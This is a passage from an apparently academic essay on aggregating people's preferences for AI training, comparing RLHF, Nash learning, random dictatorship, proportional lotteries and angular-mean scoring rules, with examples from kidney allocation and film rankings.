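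*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither method protects minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, both methods give it every time, whereas a random dictatorship would give it 51% of the time. The paper also shows that no method can reproduce a random dictatorship from pooled comparisons when there are more than two options, because populations with different favourites can produce the same comparisons. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers x, y, z and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair is tied, and a random dictatorship would never choose y, because it is nobody's favourite. If half instead ranked them y, x, z and the other half z, x, y, every pair would still be tied, but a random dictatorship would choose y half the time.

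This is consistent with the result about pooled ratings and random raters, because when the model chooses between two options, a random dictatorship requires only the share of people who prefer each one. An endpoint lottery needs people's first choices from a much longer list, so ordinary comparison data would not supply its weights.

Kim and colleagues propose an approximation that gives each option a probability proportional to its worst result in any head-to-head comparison, measured as the share of people who prefer it. That share is an upper limit on how many people can rank the option first. In the running example, the worst results are 40% for a, 35% for b, 25% for c, 60% for m and zero for the status quo, which give probabilities of 25%, 22%, 16%, 37.5% and zero. The expected values for A, B and C are 0.51, 0.48 and 0.38, all higher than under the plain lottery but lower than if m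 were chosen for certain.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave every film at least 49% of the probability it would have had under a random dictatorship. Standard training and Nash learning each gave no chance to at least one film that somebody ranked first. The proportional method's choices were less popular as a result. People preferred them to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. The results were weaker for language models. When the researchers trained one to name colours, the least well represented colour got only 9% of its proportional probability.

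### Proportional shares over many decisions

A rule that makes many decisions can also give each group a share of them without using randomness. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, studied fixed scoring rules, which rank patients or other candidates by a weighted sum of their features. The usual way to combine people's preferred weights is to average them. If 60% of people want one set of weights and 40% want exactly the opposite, the average is a scaled-down version of the majority's weights, so the minority loses every comparison.

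Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction in space and choose the direction with the smallest weighted average of squared angles. They call this the angular mean. If candidates' features are spread evenly in all directions, two rules that are t degrees apart agree on a share 1 − t/180 of comparisons. In the example with opposite groups, the angular mean minimizes

0.6 · t² + 0.4 · (180 − t)²,

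where t is its angle from the majority. The answer is 72 degrees, so the rule agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on 40%. They proved that in general every group agrees with the rule on at least a share of comparisons equal to its share of the population.

The two groups' directions in this example are exact opposites, and the rule's direction is 72 degrees from one and 108 degrees from the other, so it has to point mostly toward some feature that neither group cares about. If the groups disagree only about whether to favour patients who have waited longer, the rule might rank patients mainly by age. Age would then decide which group gets its way in each case, much as a lottery would. The patients might reasonably object to this, even if both groups think they get their share.

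The guarantee holds only over the long run. No fixed scoring rule can ensure proportional agreement within every batch of candidates, though the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. More flexible rules can do better by reducing a group's influence after it has helped choose a candidate. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) considers a related problem in which raters rank a model's answers to a series of prompts, and raters who agree on one prompt may disagree on the next. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) examines similar guarantees when decisions arrive one at a time, including cases where AI models vote on people's behalf.

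In tests with data on kidneys, food donation and trolley problems, people's preferred weights were similar enough that every rule Baharav and colleagues tried was proportional. The rules differed once the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. With the kidney data, the ordinary average gave the worst-off of 404 people about 0.3 times their proportional share of agreement, while the angular mean gave the worst-off person 3.3 times theirs. But proportionality is a weak protection for someone whose views few others share, because one person's share is only 1/404. Even 3.3 times that share means agreeing with the person on less than 1% of comparisons, while a coin toss would agree with them on about half.

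### A permanent blend and a single draw

A random dictatorship is equivalent to a fixed model only in its expected effects. If two people disagree about every decision, each can get their way half the time under a fixed model, while a single draw gives one of them every decision and the other none.

Developers can also retrain a model when people complain, whereas the loser of an endpoint lottery might have no later chance to object. An AI system that blends raters' preferences is therefore closer to a division of the future by weight than to an endpoint lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which developers train several models to represent different outlooks and draw one at random for each use. This is a real lottery, but because the draw is repeated, those who lose once can expect to win at other times.

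Even the equality of expected effects depends on assumptions that would probably fail for a whole future. The impact framework assumes a fixed list of decisions, so the choice in one case doesn't affect which cases arise later. But the winner of an endpoint lottery could decide what questions anyone faces from then on. The equality also assumes linear utility, which means that getting one's way in twice as many similar cases is worth twice as much. This would not fit people who need at least half of the resources to achieve anything, or who want a practice to exist nowhere.

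The measured losses of 16% to 42% are based on what people preferred when they answered, sometimes after little thought. In the kidney data, people who saw the same question again changed their answer about 7% of the time. Idealized reflection might remove such inconsistencies and bring people's values closer together, but it might also turn small differences in weights into large ones. Most raters already agree that a patient who would gain more years of life has a stronger case for a kidney. But people can agree on such things today and still want very different futures, as Forethought argues about health and wealth. The modest loss in the kidney data is therefore weak evidence that an endpoint lottery would also lose little.
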